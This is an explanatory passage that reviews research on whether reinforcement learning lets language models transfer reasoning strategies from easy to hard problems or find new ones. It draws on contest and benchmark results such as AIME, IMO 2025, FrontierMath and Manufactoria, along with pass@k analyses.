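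Sun, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on six skills at once, including rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. They used 1,000 problems per skill, all from the simplest tier. The model almost never succeeded for about 200 training steps, and then its success rate jumped to about 70%.

The exploratory tests used faster objects, more complicated polygons and smaller boxes, where objects collide more often. The trained model solved 70–85% of new problems in the simplest tier, 50–75% in the second, 15–50% in the third, and under 10% in the hard tier. Before training, it solved almost none of the harder problems.

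On combined motions, such as a box that moves while gravity acts on the ball, the model's pass rate rose to 60–70%, again from near zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues argue that the result differs from OMEGA's because a programmer can join code for gravity to code for moving walls without a new idea, whereas a mathematical problem that combines two skills may need a step that neither skill includes. This is plausible, but the DELTA model was also newer, and it practised six related skills together, while the OMEGA model practised two that were sometimes barely related.

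The transformative tests used special starting conditions that produce perfectly periodic motion, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. The trained model's score on these tests stayed near zero. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues, such cases require the solver to discover new invariants, meaning quantities that stay constant throughout the motion. That is open to doubt, because the laws of collision are the same on a periodic path as on any other, so a correct simulator would give the right position without detecting that the path repeats. The near-zero scores show that the model's programs were less general than their results on ordinary paths suggested, but the model may have needed only more accurate code, not a new idea.

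*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar weakness for data structures. Models trained on building binary search trees, which keep single numbers in order, and then had to build k-d trees, which organise points in several dimensions. The training helped only slightly. Training directly on k-d trees helped much more, so the models could learn the new operations but had not learned them from the simpler ones.

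### Dropping a strategy that works

A model can also fail on harder problems by abandoning a strategy it has already learned. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed an experiment to observe this. They gave a model an output and the source code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, then asked for several different inputs that would produce that output.

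Suppose the function replaces each digit with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, wrapping round at the end, and the output is 22. If the input is ab, then a and b must differ by 2, so a solver can choose b freely and work out inputs such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this strategy *derivation*. The alternative, *enumeration*, is to guess whole strings and run each one through the function. This works well enough for two digits, but with ten digits there are ten billion strings to try.

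They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers per problem. On new functions of the same kind, the model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. An AI judge labelled the solutions and agreed with a human check on 96 out of 100. They then made the problems harder in four ways: asking for more answers, lengthening the outputs, doing both, and using functions whose output differs in length from the input. When they only asked for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, the model used derivation in fewer than half of its solutions. On the functions that change the length, accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model listed guesses until it reached its length limit.

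The remedy was to replace half the training problems with functions that have exactly one valid input for each output, such as "reverse the string and add 1 to every digit". The new problems are less like the test, which asks for several answers, and are not clearly harder. Accuracy on familiar problems hardly changed, but on the length-changing functions, average accuracy over three runs rose from 5% to 22%, and the share of derivation rose from 48% to 93%. Adding more functions of the original kind had no such effect, so greater variety does not explain the gain.

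Pang and Wang explain the result by the amount of information a solution requires. If M of the N possible strings are correct, finding one takes

D = log₂(N / M)

bits. Suppose an input has five digits, so that N is 100,000. If 100 inputs are correct, D is about 10 bits, and a lucky guess is not out of the question. If only one is correct, D is about 16.6 bits, and guessing almost never pays. They also show that training on final answers alone credits each step of reasoning, on average, with the change it makes to the chance of eventual success. (For GRPO this holds approximately, when the groups of attempts are large.) Working out one digit for certain leaves a tenth of the candidates, while rejecting one guess leaves 99,999 out of 100,000. Problems with a single answer therefore widen the gap in reward between deriving and guessing.

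When three quarters of the training problems had a single answer, the model derived more often than the one trained on an even mixture, but it was less accurate. It made more arithmetic slips and sometimes gave too few answers. The model trained on the even mixture still failed on more than three quarters of the length-changing problems.

This study shows that a low score on a harder test does not necessarily mean a model lacks the right strategy. The first model had learned the strategy and used it on most familiar problems, yet its accuracy on the hardest test was about as low as if it had never learned it. Training on different easy problems was enough to improve accuracy, without any harder ones. This is compatible with the pessimist's second premise, that training strengthens only what a model already produces, but it means that an overseer who can check only easy problems still has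 some influence over which strategies the model uses on hard ones.

### Stronger models and missing reruns

Pang and Wang's choice of model limits their result. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar problems after training, too low for its failures on harder ones to be informative. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps, and they excluded it because it had so little left to learn. They therefore demonstrated the shift from deriving answers to guessing in a model for which the task was just within reach, and a stronger model might never make that shift.

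The same doubt applies to OMEGA, the bouncing-ball tests and the planning study, whose trained models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Later work with OMEGA does little to remove it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) retrains the same Qwen2.5-7B model on five of OMEGA's templates. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) uses models with up to 14 billion parameters, but its reinforcement learning includes some of the problems OMEGA reserves for testing, so it can't show what happens when a strategy is missing from training.

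One comparison supports the idea that models benefit from seeing varied strategies. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate 50,000 varied solutions and another to imitate 50,000 similar ones. With 64 attempts per problem, the first copy went on to solve 45.4% of the held-out problems and the second 39.4%.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of OMEGA's original transformative experiment with a much larger model. Sun, Hu and colleagues tested four of the strongest models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the transformative problems without further training. All four struggled with the intersecting graphs and some of the polynomials. But nobody outside the companies knows which strategies those models had practised, so their scores measure how hard the problems were in 2025 and provide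 little evidence about transfer.

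## Benchmarks where models stalled, and what happened next

For larger models, the main evidence comes from public benchmarks, which are less controlled. Scores on several of them stopped rising for a time, and the unsolved problems seemed to be the ones that needed a new idea. Models have since solved most of those problems. Whether that counts against the pessimistic argument depends on why the scores stopped rising.

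### Why a score stops rising

A *plateau* is a period in which a score hardly rises although developers keep adding whatever had been raising it, such as training examples or attempts per problem. One possible cause is that errors multiply. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of a correct solution is

s^n

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step problem. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. A model that stalls because its errors compound in this way already has a workable strategy. It succeeds occasionally, and more attempts or more reliable steps will raise its score.

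The model may instead lack knowledge, such as a theorem that the solution depends on. Or it may have all the necessary knowledge but lack the strategy, in which case further attempts mostly repeat the same failure. Hints help distinguish these cases, since a model that succeeds once given the theorem was missing knowledge, while one that needs the plan was missing the strategy. LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, makes a similar distinction by labeling whether a problem mainly requires knowledge, logic or a single observation. Failures on the observation problems are the most likely to come from a missing strategy, although a solver can also have seen the observation before.

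### The AIME ladder

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined the thirty problems of the 2024 AIME to find out what was holding models back in contest mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, had written for other problems, and tested it with at least eight attempts per AIME problem. They also tested models that other groups had trained, including one that started from the same base model and learned from about a million solutions.

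| Tier | Problems | Base model | After 1,000 solutions | After 1 million solutions | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 72% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 14% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard | 12 | 1% | 28% | 65% | 78% |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% |

The jump on medium problems is partly due to how the tier was defined, since it consists of problems that lightly fine-tuned models got right more than half the time. Training on a thousand solutions from a single subject, whether calculus, inequalities or logic puzzles, worked about as well as training on a mixture, and accuracy on medium problems stayed between 87% and 93%. Short solutions worked less well than long ones. The training therefore seems to have taught long reasoning and frequent self-checks, but few methods for particular problems. It probably drew out ability that the base model already had,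 as Hase and colleagues suspected of their easy examples.

On the hard tier, adding more training data brought diminishing gains. Accuracy was 38% after training on 2,000 solutions, 52% after 10,000, about 48% for a model trained on 114,000, and 65% for one trained on a million. Sun, Zhou and colleagues describe 65% as a ceiling, but only one model had that much training data, so we cannot tell from the data whether accuracy had levelled off. Two other models scored higher, so the problems themselves did not set this limit. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored 71%, and STILL-3, which could run Python code while reasoning, scored 73%.

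Sun, Zhou and colleagues put most of the failures on hard problems down to multiplying errors. One problem concerns a triangle ABC with AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10 and the circle through its corners. The tangents at B and C meet at D, the line AD meets the circle again at P, and the solver must find AP. They split the solution into four sub-questions and gave them to LIMO, a model fine-tuned on about 800 solutions. It answered them correctly in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of attempts, which predicts

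1 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

for the whole problem. LIMO solved it once in eight attempts, or 12.5%, which is consistent with the prediction. But the figures hardly describe a gradual build-up of slips. The first three steps together would succeed 77% of the time, and nearly all the damage comes from the fourth.

Another hard problem shows that reliability and strategy are difficult to separate. A tetrahedron has three pairs of equal opposite edges, with lengths √41, √80 and √89, and the solver must find the radius of its inscribed sphere. The study's solution calculates the volume with the Cayley–Menger determinant, a laborious formula that uses all six edge lengths, and LIMO failed that step in every attempt. The three lengths are the face diagonals of a 4 by 5 by 8 box, since 16 + 25 = 41, 16 + 64 = 80 and 25 + 64 = 89. The tetrahedron fits inside the box and fills a third of it, so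 its volume is 160/3. LIMO's failures on this problem look like poor arithmetic, but a solver who sees the box doesn't need the determinant, so a better strategy would also have prevented them.

### A strategy that R1 listed and rejected

Imitation training barely improved performance on the extremely hard tier, whatever the amount of data. One of the tier's four problems is to find the probability that, if each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red.

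The simplest plan is to split into cases by the number of blue corners. With five or more, no colouring works because there are too few red positions. With three or fewer, some rotation always works. A rotation fails only if it carries a blue corner to a blue position. Three blue corners form six ordered pairs, which rule out at most six rotations. The rotation that moves nothing also fails, so at least one of the eight rotations works. These cases contain 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 colourings. With exactly four blue corners, 22 of the 70 colourings work, so the answer is 115/256.

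R1 instead split the problem by angle of rotation. Many colourings work for several angles, so it had to use inclusion–exclusion, which means adding up the colourings for each angle, subtracting those counted twice, adding back those subtracted too often, and so on. R1 wrote that this would be complex, but did not switch to the simpler split, and ended with 41/256.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues then tried to find out what R1 was missing. When they asked it only to list ways of splitting the problem, it included the number of blue corners. When they asked which way would simplify the calculation most, it chose one based on the rotations. When given the four-blue case as a separate question, it correctly counted 22. Three general hints failed, including one to avoid inclusion–exclusion and count something else. A hint to split the problem by the arrangement of the blue corners succeeded.

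R1 therefore had the necessary knowledge and could carry out the hardest case. It could even name the right strategy, but it misjudged how much work each option would take. In Wiggins's terms, the solution was inside R1's space, but R1's search rules led elsewhere. The pessimistic argument depends on a stronger kind of failure than this. The failure also hardly matters for a model that can run code, because a short program can check all 256 colourings. With Python, STILL-3 succeeded in 8 of 32 attempts (25%) on the extremely hard tier, compared with 3 for R1 and 1 for QwQ-32B.

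By 2026, contests at this level no longer separated the leading models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 80 problems from the AIME and the easier AMC contests, and the models answered between 95% and 100% correctly. The problems and their solutions had long been public, so memorization may have raised the scores.

### The sixth Olympiad problem

New contests avoid that difficulty. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI attempted the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which asks for full proofs. Both solved the same five and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both scored zero on the sixth, which only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved completely, as Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

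The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about new abilities. It based this partly on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. The hardest of the five mostly requires trying obvious things, such as putting prime numbers into the given condition. On the easiest, a person can see at a glance that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models proved this without the geometric insight, but needed paragraphs of algebra to do it.

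Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems by prompting publicly available models to check and revise their own proofs, with no further training. Those models must already have had strategies good enough to solve those five.

In the sixth problem, the solver places non-overlapping rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid of unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The goal is to find the smallest possible number of tiles. A natural first idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the rest of each row with one strip on either side. The first and last rows need only one strip each, so this takes 4,048 tiles.

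A grid of 4 by 4 shows how to do better. The diagonal plan takes six tiles. Suppose instead that the uncovered squares are the second in the top row, the fourth in the next, then the first, then the third. A 2-by-2 tile fits in the middle, four tiles of two squares each go round it like the sails of a windmill, and the total is five. Larger versions of this pattern cover a grid of k² by k² squares with

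k² + 2k − 3

tiles. For k = 45, that is 2,112.

The solver must then prove that no arrangement does better. *Notes on IMO 2025* (zhangshaojia07, 2026) treats the uncovered squares as a permutation by listing the column of the uncovered square in each row. The small example becomes 2, 4, 1, 3. Let n be the number of rows, a the length of the permutation's longest rising sequence, and b the length of its longest falling one. Any tiling needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres shows that a × b is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n, which is 90 here. The minimum is therefore 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

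According to Epoch AI, no language model found even the right number. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025) attributes the difficulty both to the geometry and to the need to connect a tiling problem with a fairly obscure theorem. The proof is also long, and a computer-checked version by lean-tom (2026) runs to about 4,700 lines. The failure is a poor test of any single explanation because the problem demands an unusual construction, a change of representation, specialised knowledge and a long argument that can go wrong at many points.

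A year later, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, closed the gap by earning full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, compared with five in 2025, so the newer contest was probably not much easier. The organisers graded both systems' proofs. An investor reported full marks for four more models, but AI agents graded that test, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, so the two official scores cannot come from remembering published solutions. The systems may still have used familiar methods, because Olympiad problems are new combinations of ideas that contestants practise for years.

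### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark moves from contest problems to research-level questions. When it launched in November 2024 with three tiers of difficulty, leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added fifty harder problems as Tier 4. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. They typically spent some weeks on a small piece of research, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code and use up to a million tokens (word fragments), and is marked only on its final answer.

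Epoch AI once wrote that some of the problems in its FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark might resist AI for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

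The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the fifty problems and removed 7 more, after OpenAI had found more errors than expected. Faulty questions or answer keys can produce a plateau by themselves, because correct solutions get no credit. But even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the launch score on the other 31 would have been only about 8%, so the errors explain little of the rise since then. They matter more for GPT-5.4 Pro's intermediate score of 38%, which could have been as high as 61% on the sound problems.

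OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see many of the problems, so its models may have had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, so early access does not seem to have helped that model.

The models' first three solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the combinatorialist Jay Pantone judged earlier solutions to two of his problems valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem's author said models kept failing on it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, and that attempting a proof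 might have shown them that the truth was more subtle.

A score based on final answers would have counted all of these successes equally, but the routes to them have different implications. The preprint supplied missing knowledge, and numerical shortcuts replace an insight with computation. The last unsolved problem, which was also Pantone's, is the clearest candidate for a change of strategy. Its design made shortcuts difficult, and he said GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

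### Puzzles built to resist practice

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be hard to solve with practised methods. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in unfamiliar, abstract environments and measures how efficiently it learns to act in them, compared with the number of actions people need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the environments.

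ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It scored 99.9% overall. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored only 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The harness used for the higher score keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

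Live Science presents the difference as a reason to doubt the headline figure, since rival developers could not use the better harness. The difference is also useful evidence about plateaus, because the model was the same in both tests and so did not gain 37 points by learning new strategies in training. Much of the trouble in the lower-scoring test was that the model lost track of its own reasoning, but an observer who saw only that score might have concluded that the remaining puzzles needed ideas the model did not have.

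A model can also prepare for unfamiliar puzzles by practising on other games how to try an action, watch what changes and guess the rule. ARC-AGI-3 makes it hard to reuse the solution to a particular puzzle, but it may reward a model that has practised this general strategy for exploring.

### New strategies, known strategies or more search

Showing that a later model has new strategies requires a way to count them, which is hard. Sun, Zhou and colleagues print a human solution that they describe as completely different from R1's, but the two follow much the same plan. The problem is to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. Both solutions assume that the longest such box has two equal sides, and both arrive at sides of 2, 2 and 23/4. The human solution explains its steps more fully.

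Yang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at such a count. For each of 80 problems, they collected the solutions people posted on the AoPS website and grouped them by decisive step, which gave 217 strategies in all. They then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to solve each problem in several different ways. Two AI models matched the answers to the human strategies, and people settled the disagreements.

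One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One can split into cases by the colour of the cube left over, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Or one can notice that each tower of eight determines the ninth cube, so that there are as many towers of eight as of nine:

9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260

GPT-5.4 proposed another route, which starts from all 3^8 colourings and subtracts those with too many cubes of one colour. The study counts this as the same strategy as splitting into cases, but it would be new under the definition used for the marble problem, which treated counting everything and subtracting as a separate plan. The totals depend on many such decisions.

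Gemini produced the most valid strategies, 184, and Claude the fewest, 110. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' range is narrower than people's, especially in geometry. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human list pools the work of a whole community and each model answered only once. Together the four models found 225 valid strategies, slightly more than the 217 on the human list. They found 175 of the human strategies and 50 that were not on the list. Those 50 are new only relative to the solutions collected from one website, and any of them may have been in the models' training data.

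Each repeated round of asking added fewer new strategies. On 20 of the problems, the combined number of strategies rose from 144 to 167 with a second round and to 177 with a third. Only two of the 33 additions were missing from the human list. At least on contest problems, extra attempts mostly produced known strategies that were absent from the first round.

Much of the progress on these benchmarks could come from searching a large stock of known strategies more thoroughly. That fits the five Olympiad problems that were solved with better prompting, and the octagon problem, where R1 had the right option on its list. It explains the last Tier 4 problem less well, but even there, a solution close to the problem author's shows only that the model reached a strategy some person already had. Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test, and GPT-6 Astra solved two from a set of 68 based on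 questions by Paul Erdős, as henry reports.

Where a strategy came from may matter less to an overseer than whether the model can find it when needed, and the leading models now score highly on the pessimists' examples. But nobody outside the companies knows how many hard problems with checkable answers these models trained on, so the high scores may not be examples of easy-to-hard transfer. The scores also don't show whether training created a strategy or made a rare one common. To find out, researchers need many attempts from the model as it was before training.

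## Can reinforcement learning find a strategy the base model never uses?

The pessimist's second premise was that training strengthens only strategies the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning is an exception because worked solutions can show the model a strategy it has never tried. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts, so it is less clear where a new strategy would come from.

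### One step of GRPO

Most experiments on this question use GRPO, the training method from the OMEGA experiments, or a close relative. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. For a group of G attempts at the same problem, it subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward r:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

(The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of A but not its sign.) Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

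Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.125, so each correct attempt has A = 0.875 and each wrong one has A = −0.125. If all 16 fail, the average is 0, every A is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A strategy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will be missing from 99.8% of groups of 16.

### The case that training only reweights

The best-known defence of the premise is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, a base model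 with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only makes some of the model's existing lines of reasoning more common and others rarer. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved almost all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they measured this on only two problems.

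The base models might have guessed some answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the AIME, they could judge six such problems for the base model, and it produced at least one sound solution to five of them. The results in programming looked the same, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

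In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave eight trained models and their base models the same questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. In all eight pairs, the questions that only the base model solved outnumbered those that only the trained model solved.

One of them was ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning. Its developers, four of whom also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, had argued in 2025 that such training expands what a model can solve. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and modifies GRPO to keep the model exploring. For example, it penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved.

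That ratio makes the training look worse than it was, because the base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. ProRL lost 6.8% of those and gained a similar share, 5.7%, of the other 841.

The mathematics scores at these budgets should also be read with some caution, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 8,192 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems with that many attempts and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Wu and colleagues also found that training made final answers much less varied, which gives the trained model fewer chances to be right by accident.

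By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model however many attempts Yue and colleagues allowed. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one base model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva, the model trained by imitation solved 67%, the base model 63% and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55%. With one attempt, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 41% and the one trained by imitation 36%.

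### What "never" means

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it also gives some probability to every finite text. Strictly speaking, then, the base model has some chance of using any strategy, but so does a model that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues accept this, and argue that what matters is that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

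If a strategy has a chance s of appearing in one attempt, its chance of appearing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

For s = 1/10,000, the chance of seeing the strategy at least once is about 1.3% in 128 attempts, 10% in 1,024 and 56% in 8,192. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 attempts. A score of zero at pass@128 therefore does not prove that a strategy is absent. For a single problem, 128 failures rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates above 2.3%. Even 8,192 failures are consistent with a rate of 1 in 2,800.

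On several other tasks where ProRL seemed to have discovered a new strategy, the base model could also solve most of the puzzles given enough attempts. One task is to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points have the same colour. With one attempt per puzzle, ProRL solved 88% and the base model solved none. The base model solved 41% with 1,024 attempts and 90% with 4,096, so its chance of solving a typical puzzle on any one attempt was about 1 in 2,000. On a set of dice puzzles, the base model again started at zero but reached 100% with 8,192 attempts, whereas ProRL needed only 32. ProRL kept a clear lead on a box-moving task called boxnet, where it solved 49% with 16,384 attempts and the base model solved 35%. This is better evidence that training made new problems solvable, though the base model's score was still rising slowly.

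These examples also show that "only reweighting" can be a very large change. Wu and colleagues work out what happens if training multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a problem relative to the wrong ones by the same factor w. A success rate of c becomes

wc / (1 − c + wc)

With c = 1/10,000 and w = 10,000, the new rate is one half. Under this ideal form of reweighting, pass@k can never fall, so the losses that both groups observed must have another cause. The cause is probably that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so making an approach more likely on one problem can make a useful approach less likely on another. On a task that required counting the legs of a group of animals, the ProRL model solved 28% of problems with one attempt and only 30% with 1,024, while its base model went from 4% to 40%.

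### Manufactoria

The strongest counterexample to the premise comes from DELTA, the benchmark that also contains the bouncing-ball problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have seen either in pretraining.

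A Manufactoria program consists of two kinds of node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour at the back. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot exactly when its tape contains a given sequence, such as BRRR (one blue followed by three reds).

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 0% on this family at pass@128. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which would be unlikely if its average success rate were above about 1 in 4,300. Ordinary GRPO gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every test and 0 to all others. It made no progress because every attempt in a group earned the same reward of 0.

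Sun, Cao and colleagues then gave partial credit, using the fraction of test tapes that a program handled correctly as the reward. For example, a faulty program for BRRR might look for the sequence only at the start of the tape, so it wrongly rejects RBRRR. Another might first skip any reds at the start, so it correctly accepts RBRRR but still wrongly rejects BBRRR. Under the all-or-nothing reward both programs score 0, so GRPO does not favour either. Under partial credit the second program scores higher, so training can move the model towards it.

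Partial credit alone was not enough. The score levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passed every test. One likely reason is that partial credit also gives high scores to bad programs. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct.

They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model ended at nearly 100% on the test puzzles. Sun, Cao and colleagues call this jump *grokking*, a term other researchers had used for what happens when small networks memorise their training data and only much later start to generalise. Sun, Cao and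 colleagues saw a similar jump on HAS with a different model, which had 14 billion parameters.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. After training on the simplest families, one copy of the model practised matching whole tapes to a pattern, such as RBR repeated any number of times, and could then learn HAS. Another copy practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, which was about equally difficult, but it made little progress on HAS. Partial credit was therefore needed only because plain GRPO could not get the model from failing every attempt to its first successes.

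The jump may not mean that the model found a new strategy. Sun, Cao and colleagues print one attempt at the BRRR puzzle from before training and one from after. In both, the model plans a machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. The earlier program rejects the robot at the first colour that does not fit and omits the keywords that specify each node's type. The later program instead goes back to the right point in the sequence. For example, if it has seen one blue and another follows, it treats the second as the possible start of the sequence. That correction is essential, but in this example at least, the model seems to have learned to carry out a plan it already had.

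The method also failed on a puzzle family that seems to need a bigger change in strategy. In PREPEND, the program must put a sequence such as BR at the front of the tape, although painters can add colours only at the back. A program can solve this by painting a marker and then BR at the back, moving the old colours one by one from the front to the back, and stopping when it reaches the marker. Partial credit rose a little during training and then stalled, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

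### A few decisions in each solution

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the effect of training inside individual solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%).

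Some of the borrowed decisions look trivial. All the hybrid solutions began with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The later decisions contributed more. About three quarters of those in the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were words like "Wait" that introduce a check. Inserting such words by fixed rules did harm. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when the base model had to write "Wait" at certain points after a formula, so the benefit depends on where the check comes.

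Small differences of this kind can make a whole solution very rare. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices and the base model makes each of them correctly 40% of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 10,000 attempts, although no single correct choice is unusual for it. Training that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time would raise the success rate to 60%. This training reweights choices the base model already makes, but the result would look like a new ability to someone who saw only a few complete attempts.

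Borrowing decisions also avoided some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The hybrid takes more compute per attempt because both models run at every step. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result does not show that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning the base model could not produce.

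### Puzzles that improved mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, published in May 2026, describes a case in which a model was rewarded in one subject and tested in another. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, had learned mathematics in its earlier training. The new training used only four kinds of logic puzzle. The test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult competition problems, with 32 attempts at each.

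The base model scored 0% on all four puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to learn from. The model therefore first imitated correct puzzle solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model. This raised its mathematics score from 16% to 23%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles, with partial credit for partly correct boards, raised it to 29%. A separate run from the same starting point added a novelty bonus and reached 36%. The bonus went only to correct attempts and was larger when they contained tokens to which the model had assigned low probability before reinforcement learning.

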